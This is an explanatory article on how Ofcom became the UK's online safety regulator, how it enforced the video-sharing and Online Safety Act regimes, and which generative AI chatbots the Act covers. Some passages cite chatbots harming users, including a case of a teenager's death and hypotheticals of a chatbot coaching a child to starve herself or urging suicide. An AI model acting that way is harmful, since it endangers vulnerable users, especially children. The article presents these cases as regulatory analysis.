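# How Ofcom became the UK's online safety regulator and took on generative AI

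## Ofcom's origins and its first powers over online video

The Office of Communications (Ofcom) is the United Kingdom's independent communications regulator. It oversees television and radio, fixed-line and mobile telecoms, video on demand, post, and the radio spectrum that wireless devices use. Since 2023 it has also been the country's online safety regulator under the Online Safety Act. It has since applied that law to generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. Its powers over material that users upload began earlier, in 2020, with a narrow set of rules for video-sharing platforms (VSPs) such as TikTok and OnlyFans.

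### Who runs Ofcom and who pays for it

Ofcom is a statutory corporation, not a government department. Under the Office of Communications Act 2002, as amended, its board has between three and thirteen members. The Secretary of State, the responsible cabinet minister, appoints the chair and other non-executive members. Scottish ministers, Welsh ministers and Northern Ireland's economy minister appoint one member each. The chair and non-executives choose the chief executive, with the Secretary of State's approval, and executives must be a minority of the board as far as practicable. Sir Ian Cheshire became chair in June 2026, and Dame Melanie Dawes is the chief executive.

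Ministers therefore decide much about who sits on the board, but Ofcom does not act on behalf of the Crown and its staff are not Crown servants. It makes its own decisions in particular cases and answers for them to Parliament and in the courts. According to Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), it appeared before 18 select committees and all-party groups across the UK in the year to March 2026. However, in a description of itself for the trade body IAB UK, Ofcom wrote that it can do "no more or no less" than its governing Act spells out. It could therefore act on video platforms, and later on AI services, only where they fell within Parliament's definitions.

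Ofcom is funded mainly by industry. When ministers set it up, they expected the companies it regulated to pay almost all of its costs, and later regimes have followed the same approach. Video-sharing platforms became liable for an annual fee from April 2022. The first charging year for large online services is 2026/27. *Platforms have final say in UK Online Safety Act fees*, by the news service MLex (2025), puts the threshold at £250 million of qualifying worldwide revenue, with an exemption for companies that earn less than £10 million of that revenue in the UK. Ofcom does not keep the fines it imposes, but collects them on behalf of Parliament, as its *Section 400 Accounts 2025-2026* record.

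### Five regulators become one

A government white paper of December 2000 proposed a single regulator for a sector that then had five. The explanatory notes to the Communications Act 2003 list them:

- the Broadcasting Standards Commission, which ruled on complaints about standards and fairness in programmes;
- the Director General of Telecommunications, who ran the regulator Oftel and enforced telecoms operators' licences;
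- the Independent Television Commission, which licensed commercial television and set its programme standards;
- the Radio Authority, which licensed and regulated all non-BBC radio;
- the Secretary of State, who managed non-military radio spectrum through the Radiocommunications Agency.

Parliament set up Ofcom in two steps. The main bill could not become law before mid-2003, and merging five organisations would take time, so the 2002 Act created Ofcom early, with no regulatory powers and the single function of preparing for its later role. The explanatory notes to the Act describe a procedure for winding Ofcom up if the government dropped its plans. The Communications Act followed in July 2003, and Ofcom took over its predecessors' work on 29 December that year.

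Section 3 of the 2003 Act sets out Ofcom's general duties. The principal duty is to further the interests of citizens in communications matters and the interests of consumers in the relevant markets, "where appropriate by promoting competition". The section originally also required Ofcom to secure the best use of spectrum, wide availability of communications services, a broad range of good television and radio from a sufficient number of providers, and protection of audiences from offensive or harmful material, unfair treatment and invasions of privacy. Ofcom must also regulate transparently, proportionately and only where action is needed, and must consider such matters as the vulnerability of children, investment and innovation. Where these duties conflict, Ofcom resolves the conflict as it thinks best, but it must publish its reasons in important cases where citizens' interests conflict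 with consumers'.

Ofcom took on three other responsibilities before online safety. It began regulating on-demand programme services, such as broadcasters' catch-up players, with the UK's first implementation of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive in 2010. It took on postal services in October 2011 under the Postal Services Act of that year. In 2003 Parliament had left the BBC's public service remit with the corporation's own Board of Governors, an exception that IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, described as controversial. Ofcom became the BBC's external regulator in April 2017 under a new Royal Charter.

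### From judging programmes to judging systems

A broadcaster chooses what it transmits. It needs a licence, and if a viewer complains about a programme, Ofcom assesses the programme against its rules. In 2025/26 Ofcom closed 65,968 broadcasting complaints, completed 25 investigations and found 14 breaches.

That method does not work well for a site where anybody can upload a video. The company does not choose the videos, and a harmful one can get through even when the safeguards are good. In its report on the first year of the VSP rules, Ofcom (2022) explained that its role was therefore to establish whether a platform had "systems and processes" that protected users effectively, not to rule on individual videos. A harmful video was evidence on that question but did not settle it. Unlike a television viewer, someone upset by a particular upload could not get a ruling on it from Ofcom.

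The law treated providers of on-demand services as having editorial responsibility because they select and arrange their programmes. A VSP provider also arranges videos, by ranking, tagging or recommending them, but leaves the selection to its users. According to the guidance in Ofcom's *Video-sharing platforms* (2021), removing uploads that broke the site's rules did not normally count as selection, so moderation did not normally make a company editorially responsible.

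Anyone can watch a television programme, but the evidence about a moderation system is held by the company that runs it. A regulator of such systems therefore depends on what companies tell it. Most of the money Ofcom later collected in fines under the VSP regime came from penalising companies for giving it inaccurate information.

### What the video-sharing rules required

The regime began with the EU's 2018 revision of its audiovisual directive, which extended the directive to video-sharing platforms and gave member states until 19 September 2020 to put the changes into national law. The UK had left the EU by then, but it still had to comply because the deadline fell within the transition period, as the law firm Clifford Chance explained in *UK implements EU content rules through Audiovisual Media Service* (2020). Ministers made the necessary regulations on 30 September. These added Part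 4B to the 2003 Act, and Part 4B's main duties took effect on 1 November 2020. In October, Ofcom was already telling companies in its guide *Regulating video-sharing platforms* (2020) that a broader online harms law would replace the regime.

Part 4B covered commercial services for which showing videos to the public was the main purpose or an essential function, and whose providers organised the videos but did not generally control which ones appeared. Private video calls and newspaper sites with embedded clips were unlikely to qualify. Companies had to work out for themselves whether they were covered. Existing services had to notify Ofcom between 6 April and 6 May 2021, and new ones had to do so before launch. By October 2022 there were 19 notified platforms, including TikTok, Snapchat, Twitch, Vimeo, BitChute and OnlyFans.

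Ofcom's first powers over online video did not cover some of the most popular video services in Britain, including YouTube and Facebook. The directive followed a country-of-origin rule, under which a platform answers to the regulator of the state where it is established, wherever its viewers are. A company with establishments in both the UK and an EU state came under Ofcom only if the centre of its activities for that service was in the UK. A platform established in Ireland was regulated there, even if it had a sister company in London. *Ofcom guidance for video sharing platform providers* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2022) lists YouTube, Facebook and Twitter as outside the UK rules for this reason. Brexit did not bring them under Ofcom. The minister who presented the post-Brexit amendments said they would maintain Ofcom's remit over video-sharing platforms but not expand it (Parallel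 Parliament, 2020).

Platforms covered by the regime had to protect everyone from videos likely to incite violence or hatred and from material that is criminal under laws on terrorism, child sexual abuse, or racism and xenophobia. Ofcom took the child sexual abuse category to include realistic computer-generated images. Platforms also had to protect under-18s from pornography and anything else that might impair their "physical, mental or moral development".

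For these purposes a statutory list, Schedule 15A, set out possible measures:

- terms and conditions that ban or restrict harmful uploads;
- tools for reporting, flagging and rating videos;
- age assurance and parental controls;
- a complaints procedure;
- media literacy tools and information.

Platforms had to take only those measures on the list that were "appropriate", which meant practicable and proportionate given the size and nature of the service, the harm in question, the people at risk, and the rights of uploaders and the public. The material most harmful to children always required the strictest access controls. Platforms had to carry out their measures properly, but this did not create a general obligation to monitor uploads. They also had to follow advertising rules, and from December 2021 the Advertising Standards Authority shared with Ofcom the job of regulating adverts that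 the platforms themselves sold.

If a provider failed to meet its duties, Ofcom could order it to take specified steps, after giving it a chance to respond. Ofcom could also fine the provider up to 5% of its relevant revenue or £250,000, whichever was greater. If penalties did not stop persistent failures, it could suspend or restrict the service.

### What Ofcom did with the powers

Ofcom spent most of the first year getting to know the companies and writing guidance, which it completed in October 2021. In summer 2022 it sent all of them formal demands for information, and it based its first-year report of October 2022 largely on their answers. Every platform had some safety measures, but few could show that they worked. Most had given little priority to assessing risk, and only two, TikTok and a small service called The Sponsor Hub, adjusted what users saw or could do by age group. Ofcom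 was least satisfied with the smaller pornography sites, where it had no confidence that their checks kept children out.

Some companies had changed their practices. OnlyFans introduced age checks for new UK subscribers, using facial age estimation from the firm Yoti. Vimeo put mature and unrated videos behind a login. Two small adult services closed their video-sharing sections because their provider concluded it could not meet Ofcom's expectations on age verification. The same kind of regular contact led to more changes later. In April 2023, for instance, Snapchat changed the default age on its sign-up screen from 18 to 13 after Ofcom complained that children could register as adults without altering anything.

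Formal penalties were rare. Ofcom's *The UK's Video-Sharing Platforms regime*, a retrospective, records four in the life of the regime:

| Date | Company (service) | Fine | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Tapnet (RevealMe) | £2,000 | Did not answer an information request |
| July 2024 | TikTok | £1.875 million | Gave inaccurate information about parental controls |
| Early 2025 | MintStars | £7,000 | Inadequate measures to keep children from pornography |
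| March 2025 | Fenix International (OnlyFans) | £1.05 million | Gave inaccurate information about age checks |

The fullest example began in July 2023, when Ofcom demanded data from TikTok on how many people used Family Pairing, the app's parental control feature, for a report on how platforms protected children. TikTok supplied figures, later found they were wrong and reported the error itself. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with a statutory information request* (2023) opened that December and ended with a decision on 23 July 2024. Ofcom fined TikTok £1,875,000 after a 25% discount for admitting liability and settling, which implies a starting figure of £2.5 million. Ofcom said the fine would have been significantly higher had TikTok not reported the error. With the online safety regime yet to begin, the fine was partly meant to deter other firms from giving careless answers.

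The fines total £2.934 million, all but £7,000 of it for failures to give Ofcom proper information. The OnlyFans penalty shows why that information mattered to Ofcom. Ofcom's first-year report had presented OnlyFans as the adult platform that took age checks seriously, and two and a half years later Ofcom fined its provider over what the provider had said about those checks.

It is harder to establish how much safer users became, because Ofcom's evidence consists mostly of changes that platforms made or promised to make. Its enforcement programme on adult sites, which ran from January 2023 to July 2025, led four of them to promise stronger age checks. Those promises are some progress, but they do not show how many children stopped seeing pornography.

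### Repeal and what carried over

The Online Safety Act, passed in October 2023, was the promised replacement. From 10 January 2024, existing UK platforms were subject to both laws. Most of the new duties did not yet apply to them, but they had to answer information demands under the new Act and notify Ofcom for fee purposes. Some of the Act's safety duties began to apply in 2025, and ministers brought the repeal of Part 4B into force on 25 July 2025.

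Ofcom has called the regime a "testbed", and the description is fair. Three days after the repeal, it published a note to industry, *Five things industry can learn from Ofcom's regulation of Video-Sharing Platforms* (2025), which said it would still talk to companies first and escalate quickly to enforcement where a provider posed a significant risk or would not engage. It also planned to keep publishing what it learned about individual services, because it had seen that press coverage put pressure on them. Risk assessment, which Ofcom could only recommend to video platforms, became a legal duty. The focus on systems was added to section 3 of the 2003 Act, where Ofcom's general duties now include securing that online services use suitable systems and processes to reduce the risk of harm from content.

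The country-of-origin rule was dropped. The new law applies to services based abroad as well, which brought YouTube and Facebook within Ofcom's reach.

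## How the Online Safety Act made Ofcom the regulator and what powers it gave

Work on the wider law began before Ofcom had any powers over online video. In April 2019 the UK government's *Online Harms White Paper* proposed a statutory "duty of care". Companies that let people share material or interact online would have to take more responsibility for their users' safety, and an independent regulator would enforce this. Ministers asked the public whether the regulator should be a new body or an existing one, and Ofcom was the only existing regulator they named as a possibility.

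### Why ministers chose Ofcom

The consultation drew more than 2,400 responses between April and July 2019. On 12 February 2020, the UK government said in its initial response on the *Online Harms White Paper* (2020) that it was "minded to" appoint Ofcom as regulator. It confirmed the choice that December, published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021 and introduced the bill in March 2022. The bill received Royal Assent and became law on 26 October 2023, four and a half years after the white paper.

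The case for Ofcom rested mostly on its experience. It already dealt with many of the large technology companies, and with large numbers of small businesses whose use of radio spectrum it licensed. As a broadcasting regulator, it had long weighed protection from harm against freedom of expression. In December 2020, the UK government's full response to the *Online Harms White Paper* consultation added that Ofcom had just started regulating video-sharing platforms, which would let it test its processes before the larger regime began.

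Ministers also expected an existing body to start work sooner than a new one. Ofcom began preparing in 2020, but it is hard to say how much time that saved, because Parliament did not pass the law until late 2023 and the main duties took effect only in 2025.

### The objections

Many people who answered the consultation wanted a different regulator. Only 38% of online respondents answered the question, but 62% of those who did preferred a new public body, often because they wanted one that specialised in technology and online safety. Some organisations also feared that the work would overwhelm an existing regulator. Ministers replied that Ofcom had a proven record and that industry would pay for the new regime. They also decided that Ofcom would not investigate individual complaints, partly because it could have received too many to handle.

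Still, the worry about Ofcom's capacity was reasonable. Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that Ofcom regards the Act as "extremely ambitious". The Act covers more than 100,000 services and over 130 priority offences, which are crimes that services must take steps to prevent. Ofcom has had to prioritise, and it began mainly with pornography sites and age checks.

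Freedom of expression was more contentious. A critic quoted in 2019 by Press Gazette, a trade magazine for journalists, warned that the plans could violate free expression and privacy, and called for independent self-regulation instead. Ministers answered that the regulator would examine companies' systems and would not make them remove specific pieces of legal content. Adults could still post and read legal content, subject to each site's terms.

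That dealt with the fear of an official ruling on people's posts, but not with another fear raised in the consultation, that companies facing large fines would voluntarily remove too much. The December 2020 plan gave some grounds for the second fear, because it would have required the biggest platforms to set and enforce policies on legal material that might harm adults. Ministers dropped the requirement in November 2022. Under the Act, the biggest platforms must instead offer adults tools to filter some kinds of legal content, and every service must have regard to free expression when it chooses its safety measures. For children, the Act still covers legal material, including pornography and content that encourages eating disorders.

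Ofcom's independence was also in question, because ministers wanted a say over its codes of practice, which list measures companies can take to comply. In 2019 they proposed a power to direct Ofcom on the codes for terrorism and child sexual abuse. By December 2020 they wanted to be able to reject any draft code "for reasons relating to government policy", which could have let a minister change the rules on online speech for political ends. They argued that the law would preserve Ofcom's independence and define each side's role, and that the codes would go before Parliament.

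The final Act is narrower. A minister can generally direct Ofcom to change a draft code only for exceptional reasons of national security, public safety, public health or foreign relations. Ministers may also set strategic priorities, to which Ofcom must "have regard". In the first set, the UK government's *Draft Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety* (2025), ministers asked Ofcom to pay attention to emerging harms such as AI-generated content but accepted that Ofcom would decide how to respond. Ofcom must publicly explain what it will do, normally within 40 days, and review its progress every year.

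### The services the Act covers

The Act places duties on three kinds of service:

- user-to-user services, where one user may encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared, as on social networks, forums and messaging apps;
- search services, which are or include a search engine covering more than one website or database;
- services that publish pornographic content themselves.

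A pornography site can be a user-to-user service, a publisher or both, depending on who supplies its videos. The Act has no separate category for chatbots, so it applies to them only where they meet one of these definitions.

Some services, such as email, are exempt, but small companies have no general exemption. The largest services have extra duties, and Ofcom had published its register of these services by July 2026. According to the law firm Wiggin (2026), the extra duties for the top category include offering identity verification and protecting journalistic content.

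### One service's path through the system

An imaginary photo-sharing site has 800,000 monthly users in the UK, some of them teenagers. Its provider must first assess the risk of illegal content. For each kind of priority offence, it must judge how likely people are to use the site to commit it and how much harm could result, taking account of features such as private messaging. Because children use the site, the provider must also assess the risk from legal content that is harmful to them. It must keep both assessments up to date.

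Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm's running record of the regime, describes an Ofcom survey of 125 services in which 67% had completed an illegal content risk assessment. The sample was not representative, but the result suggests that many companies had not yet taken this first step.

The provider must then take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering priority illegal content, manage the risks identified in its assessment, and swiftly take down such content once it knows about it. These duties took effect on 17 March 2025, and the children's safety duties followed on 25 July 2025.

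A site that allows pornography, or content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, must use highly effective age assurance to keep children from seeing it. That means a reliable check, such as matching a user's face to photo ID or estimating age from a facial image. The provider remains responsible even if another company does the checking. In September 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Pornhub's provider, Aylo, whose age checks rely on signals from Apple. Ofcom was concerned that Aylo might not have examined the method properly before adopting it.

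The simplest way to meet the duties is to follow Ofcom's codes. The measures in them are not mandatory, but a provider that follows all the relevant ones counts as having complied, according to a UK government memorandum to Parliament. A provider that uses another method has to show that it works equally well. Under the first codes, Ofcom expects platforms where users connect with each other to hide children's profiles and locations by default and to stop accounts from sending direct messages to children they are not connected to.

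Ofcom can demand information from a provider at any point, and failing to answer is itself a breach. If Ofcom finds a weakness, it may give the company time to fix it. In April 2026 it raised concerns with Mega, which runs the file-sharing service Transfer.it, about how the company had assessed the risk of child sexual abuse images. Mega redid the assessment and began scanning for known images, and in September Ofcom closed the matter without a formal investigation.

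If Ofcom investigates a company and believes it has broken the Act, it issues a provisional notice of contravention. In recent cases the company has had 20 working days to respond. Ofcom then makes a final decision, and can order the company to take specific steps and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The 10% limit applies only to companies with more than £180 million of such revenue. Both limits are much higher than under the video-sharing rules.

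The company can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which considers whether Ofcom acted lawfully and fairly but does not decide the whole case again. Most respondents who addressed this in the 2019 consultation had wanted a full rehearing.

Ofcom needs a court order to make payment and advertising companies stop serving a site, or to make internet providers and app stores restrict access to it. It can seek such an order for the most serious failures.

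As under the video-sharing rules, Ofcom judges the provider's systems and never orders it to take down a particular photo. The provider decides whether an image is illegal.

### The scale of the fines

On 4 September 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced fines totalling £730,000 for the provider of Xgroovy, a pornography site where users upload content. It fined the company £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to respond to an information request. The company introduced age checks, then blocked UK visitors. First Time Videos, which publishes its own pornography, paid £80,000 for a similar failure and also blocked UK visitors.

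Xgroovy's main penalty of £700,000 was a hundred times MintStars' fine for the same kind of failure under the video-sharing rules. The comparison is rough because the companies are different, but Ofcom can now clearly impose fines large enough to matter to a small or medium-sized site. The penalty was still less than 4% of the £18 million that the Act allows.

Fines against individual sites have not yet measurably changed what children see overall. In October 2026 Ofcom reported that most children still said they had come across harmful content within a four-week period. It found no significant change in the nine months after the children's duties began, which it called "concerning".

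### Stronger codes in 2026

Ofcom put forward three sets of changes to its codes in 2026. Two are in force and the largest is before Parliament.

| Change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting known intimate images shared without consent | In force since 30 September |
| Written plans for handling a public safety crisis | In force since 2 November |
| Amendments to four codes, and a new code on proactive technology | Laid on 16 November; awaiting the end of parliamentary scrutiny |

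Much of this depends on hash matching. Software converts an image into a numerical code, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images. In 2020 the government put the false match rate for PhotoDNA, a widely used system, at between one in two billion and one in ten billion. The original codes already recommended that high-risk services use hash matching to detect child sexual abuse images.

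In May 2026, Ofcom's decision *Detecting intimate image abuse* extended the method to intimate images shared without consent, including explicit deepfakes. Ofcom had proposed this in June 2025 as part of a larger package, but brought the decision forward because of the urgent need to protect women and girls. It also had evidence that generative AI tools were making the abuse more common.

The measure applies to large general search services and to large user-to-user services with a medium risk of this abuse. It also applies to high-risk user-to-user services that are mainly pornographic, offer file sharing or storage, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. The imaginary photo site would therefore have to use hash matching, or something equally effective, if its risk was high. Providers have an incentive to rate their own risk lower, which is one reason Ofcom checks the assessments.

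Ofcom wants companies to use a database at least as good as StopNCII.org, the leading one for intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom reported in its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) that it had contacted 25 high-risk services. Several were adopting the StopNCII system, while others had blocked UK users. On 26 October it opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, which it did not name.

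Hash matching can recognise an image only after someone has added its hash to the database, so it will miss a newly generated deepfake the first time. The new code laid on 16 November partly addresses this. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026), the online safety minister, told Parliament that Ofcom was recommending technology to detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. The gap remains for intimate images of adults at least until spring 2027, when Ofcom plans to consult on using proactive technology against a wider range of harms.

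The amendments to the four existing codes, which cover illegal content and the protection of children on user-to-user and search services, would add several other measures:

- hash matching for known child sexual abuse images on more services, including pornography sites with user uploads, and for terrorist material;
- bans for users who generate, share or upload child sexual abuse content;
- removal of suspected illegal content from children's recommendation feeds while the service assesses it;
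- highly effective age assurance to identify children's accounts, where a service does not apply its protections against grooming to everyone.

The measures in the package are recommendations with the same legal status as the rest of the codes, so a company may use an alternative if it can show that the alternative is as effective. In *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), DCMS, the government department responsible, presented the package as new laws that sites must obey.

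Either House of Parliament can reject the changes during a 40-day scrutiny period. If neither does, Ofcom may issue them, and they take effect 21 days later. The earliest they could take effect is January 2027.

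## How generative AI entered Ofcom's work and which AI services the Act covers

Generative AI became a mass consumer product while Parliament was still debating the Online Safety Bill. In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper proposing that existing regulators apply five principles to AI in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest harmful decisions. It proposed no new regulator or immediate legislation. Ofcom therefore had to work out how far its powers, including those the bill would give it, applied to AI.

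### From research to a legal position

Three Ofcom staff members set out the regulator's early thinking that June in *What generative AI means for the communications sector* (Dellot, Harling and Smith, 2023). They saw benefits such as better visual effects for television and new data for training safety tools, but warned that fraudsters could clone a relative's voice for a phone scam and that AI tools could make instructions for self-harm easier to find. Ofcom was already talking to AI companies whose products might come under the bill, and had told broadcasters that its existing Broadcasting Code applied to synthetic media.

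Ofcom (2024) took a similar position in the AI strategy it published the following March, saying that it focused on the services people use rather than the technology behind them. AI-generated child sexual abuse material, for example, could be priority illegal content. The next two editions emphasised help for businesses. Ofcom (2025) described its support for safe innovation, and Ofcom (2026) described a "bias against intervention" combined with a willingness to act promptly where necessary. Companies in the sectors it regulates can deploy AI without its approval.

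In July 2024 Ofcom published two discussion papers on how to reduce harm from generative AI. *Deepfake Defences* divided harmful deepfakes into those meant to demean, defraud or disinform, and described safeguards available at different stages. For example, a developer can filter its model's output, and a search engine can rank sites that host deepfakes lower. For a follow-up paper, Ofcom tested common ways of watermarking AI images and examined how far someone could remove the marks.

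The other July paper was about red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the weaknesses they find. Neither paper created duties. Many of the safeguards also depend on the companies that develop AI models, and the Act applies to a developer only if it runs a covered service itself.

On 8 November 2024, Ofcom set out its reading of the law in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). It was responding to two incidents in particular. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Ofcom had then learned that users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of dead children. They included Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14 after seeing self-harm material online, and Brianna Ghey, a 16-year-old whom two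 other teenagers murdered in 2023.

Its central point was that the Act applies equally to AI-generated and human-made content that users share. A social network has the same duties over a deepfake scam video as over one with a real actor, whether the user created the video on that network or elsewhere.

A chatbot that talks to a user is a different matter, because the user may never share what it produces. The Act covers a chatbot only if the service it belongs to is a user-to-user service, a search service or a publisher of pornography. On 18 December 2025, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explained which chatbots this leaves out. A chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions:

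- it allows people to interact only with the chatbot and with no other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

Ofcom added that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament. Parliament has since given ministers a power, in section 216A, to extend the Act. The letter and the explainer set out Ofcom's interpretation of the law, and a court or tribunal could reject that interpretation.

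### Four examples

A service counts as user-to-user under section 3 of the Online Safety Act 2023 if one user could encounter another user's content. The law firm Winston Taylor explains in *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) that it does not matter whether the user meant to share the content or whether anyone else saw it.

A social network such as X is a user-to-user service whether or not it has a built-in chatbot like Grok. If a user posts an image the chatbot made, the network's duties apply to that image as they would to a photograph. Ofcom takes the same view of an app whose main feature is a chatbot, if the app lets several people talk to the chatbot in a group or share what it produces. The network's duties are much less clear for a chatbot reply that only one person can see.

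A service with a library of user-made characters is also a user-to-user service. On platforms such as Character.AI, one user can design a character based on a real or fictional person, and other users can then talk to it. Ofcom says that any text, images or videos the character creates are user-generated content. This is the Act's broadest coverage of chatbots, because it includes a conversation between one person and a character that someone else made. A character that only its creator can use would not bring a service into this category.

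A chatbot that searches the live web can be a search service under the Act even if its users never interact with each other. Ofcom's example is a tool that answers a health question with live results from medical advice websites and patient forums. A shop's chatbot that searches only the shop's own database would not qualify. The EU designated ChatGPT under its online platform law, the Digital Services Act, in August 2026, but that does not determine how the UK Act classifies it.

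The fourth example is a companion app in which each user talks privately to an AI friend or partner, with no web search and no way to share the conversation. Winston Taylor places Replika's AI girlfriend in this category and compares it to a game in which players never meet. The Act does not require the provider of such an app to assess its risks or check users' ages, even if the chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, one of the dangers Ofcom cited in its explainer.

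Small changes to the product can alter whether the Act covers it. If the companion app added a public feed of conversations or let users exchange characters, it would probably become a user-to-user service. Adding web search could make it a search service. The tests therefore depend heavily on features that have little to do with how dangerous a private conversation is.

### What pornography changes

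If the companion can generate pornographic images, video or audio, its provider must use highly effective age assurance. This duty applies even if the app doesn't let users contact each other and has no search function.

A company cannot avoid responsibility under the Act by arguing that the user wrote the prompt. Under section 79, pornography that a provider publishes includes pornography generated by an automated tool the provider makes available on its service. Section 226 likewise treats a company that offers such a tool as controlling the content the tool generates.

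However, the duty does not cover text-only pornography, because Ofcom's letter and explainer both limit it to pornographic images, video and audio. An AI companion could therefore exchange explicit messages with a 13-year-old and remain outside the Act, but it would need age checks if it produced even one kind of pornographic image.

The duty is also limited to children's access to pornography, so the provider does not have to assess whether the same chatbot gives dangerous advice about suicide or eating disorders. A provider that applied its age check to the whole app would keep children away from that advice too, but would not protect adults from it.

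### Uncovered content on a covered service

Even when the Online Safety Act 2023 plainly covers a service, the service's duties may not extend to everything its chatbot produces. This is because section 55 of the Act defines user-generated content as content that one user generates, uploads or shares and that another user can encounter. Under the same section, a bot counts as a user only if it can interact with user-generated content and the provider does not control it.

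An outside company's bot on a social network can therefore be a user, but the network's own chatbot cannot. This matters because, on a user-to-user service, section 59(14) limits the definition of illegal content to user-generated content. Winston Taylor points out that the Act limits content harmful to children in the same way. The firm thinks a provider may have to consider its own chatbot in its risk assessment, but questions whether the provider must act on the chatbot's output.

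Suppose a 14-year-old asks a social network's chatbot for advice on losing weight, and it tells her how to starve herself. The network's duties to protect children would apply if another user had sent her the same words, but they probably do not apply here, because the words came from the network's own chatbot and nobody else can see them.

The Act's coverage could be wider, because section 55 also counts content that a user generates by means of "software or an automated tool applied by the user". Someone who prompts the network's chatbot is arguably applying a tool, whoever controls it. On that reading, the chatbot's reply in a group chat would be user-generated because the other members can see it. The argument is weaker for posts that a provider's chatbot publishes without being prompted, and it does not cover private replies, which no other user can encounter.

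The same section leaves room for dispute about user-made characters. The person who designs one may write only a short description, while the platform's model composes every sentence. A platform could argue that it controls the character, so the character is not a user. Ofcom could answer that the designer applied the tool. In its letter, Ofcom concluded that the output is user-generated but did not discuss these arguments.

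Search services have no such limit, because their duties apply to whatever the search engine presents in response to a request, whether or not a user wrote it. The Act may therefore cover a summary written by a search chatbot, even though it does not cover a chatbot's private reply on a social network. But many assistants search the web for some questions and answer others from their training, and Winston Taylor finds no clear legal boundary between searching and chatting.

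The duties are also hard to apply in practice to the content they do cover. In 2024 Ofcom advised chatbot providers to have a named person responsible for compliance, well-resourced moderation, quick takedown of illegal posts and an easy way to complain. The firm Winston Taylor considers such measures poorly suited to chatbots and almost certainly insufficient. Takedown limits the spread of a post, but a person has usually read a chatbot's reply before anyone could remove it. The firm suggests looking at methods that services use for livestreams, where the same problem arises.

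### Criminal intent

Many crimes depend on what a person knew or intended, but an AI model has no obvious equivalent of criminal intent. Section 192 requires a provider judging whether a post is illegal to consider whether it can reasonably infer every element of the offence, including the mental ones, and whether it has reasonable grounds to infer a defence.

Section 59 of the Act confirms that content from a bot can amount to an offence, and section 192, in Part 11, addresses the mental element. For content generated by a bot, the provider must consider the conduct or state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot or, if the provider knows who actually controls it, of that person. Winston Taylor argues that section 59 deals with the act and leaves the mental element open, but the firm understates how far the Act addresses that element.

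This works well when somebody uses a bot as a tool, such as a fraudster who sets one up to write scam messages, because the provider can infer his intention from what he built. It works badly when a model produces something that nobody planned. The crime of encouraging suicide, for instance, requires an intention to encourage it. If a user designs a cheerful character that later urges a lonely adult to kill himself, the user and the platform may both have lacked that intention, and the message might then not count as illegal content. Winston Taylor also thinks it easier to infer intent behind a chatbot that follows fixed rules than behind a less predictable AI model.

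The gap is smaller in two situations. Some material, such as child sexual abuse images, is illegal to possess, so it matters less why a model produced it. The duties to protect children from harmful content depend on what the content is and do not require proof of a crime, so a platform for user-made characters would have to protect a child from the suicide message even if it were lawful.

### Who controls the search

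The doubt about search services concerns companies that do not run their own search engines. Section 226 of the Act defines the provider of a search service as whoever controls the operations that let users make search requests and that generate the responses. Under section 229, a search engine does not count as part of a service if the person who controls it does not control the rest of the service.

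A chatbot company can buy results from another firm's search engine and have its model turn them into an answer. The company could argue that it is only a customer of that engine, since the other firm finds and ranks the pages. Ofcom could reply that the chatbot company takes the user's request and generates the response, which is how section 226 describes the operations of a search engine. Ofcom's argument better fits what the user experiences. If the company's argument succeeded, a company might avoid the search duties by buying search results instead of building its own engine.

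In *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), a discussion paper that covers ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, Ofcom stated that it took no view on whether any specific provider's tool was a regulated search service. It had told companies in its letter a year earlier that such tools could be covered, but it had still not said which ones were.

### How many people use chatbots, and what is known about harm

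On 24 November 2026 Ofcom published research under the headline *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Ofcom found that 81% of 11 to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so every day.

The children's figures come from Ofcom's August and September survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the online safety education group Children of the Digital Age, applies the 81% to all internet users aged 8 to 17. It reports that 53% of child users turned to chatbots for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Children could give more than one reason.

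The survey is good evidence that chatbots are now an ordinary part of childhood in Britain and that a minority of children use them for companionship. It cannot show whether children come to harm, because it records what they say they do, not how chatbots affect them. The 9% is not a count of children at risk, since it may include some who simply enjoy a fictional conversation and miss others who ask a chatbot for personal advice without thinking of it as company. The 81% covers chatbots in general, so it does not show how many children use the kind of companion that falls outside the Act.

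On the same day, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions. One concern it raises, according to Children of the Digital Age, is that harm may develop over many conversations even if no single message is harmful. For example, a child might come to rely on a chatbot to settle every quarrel with friends, though researchers have not yet established how often this happens or what effects it has.

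Under section 234 of the Act, harm from content includes the cumulative effect of encountering it repeatedly. This applies only if the Act covers the service and regulates that kind of content. A long run of affectionate, individually harmless messages from a private AI companion would usually meet neither condition.

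## The first AI cases and the 2026 extension of the law

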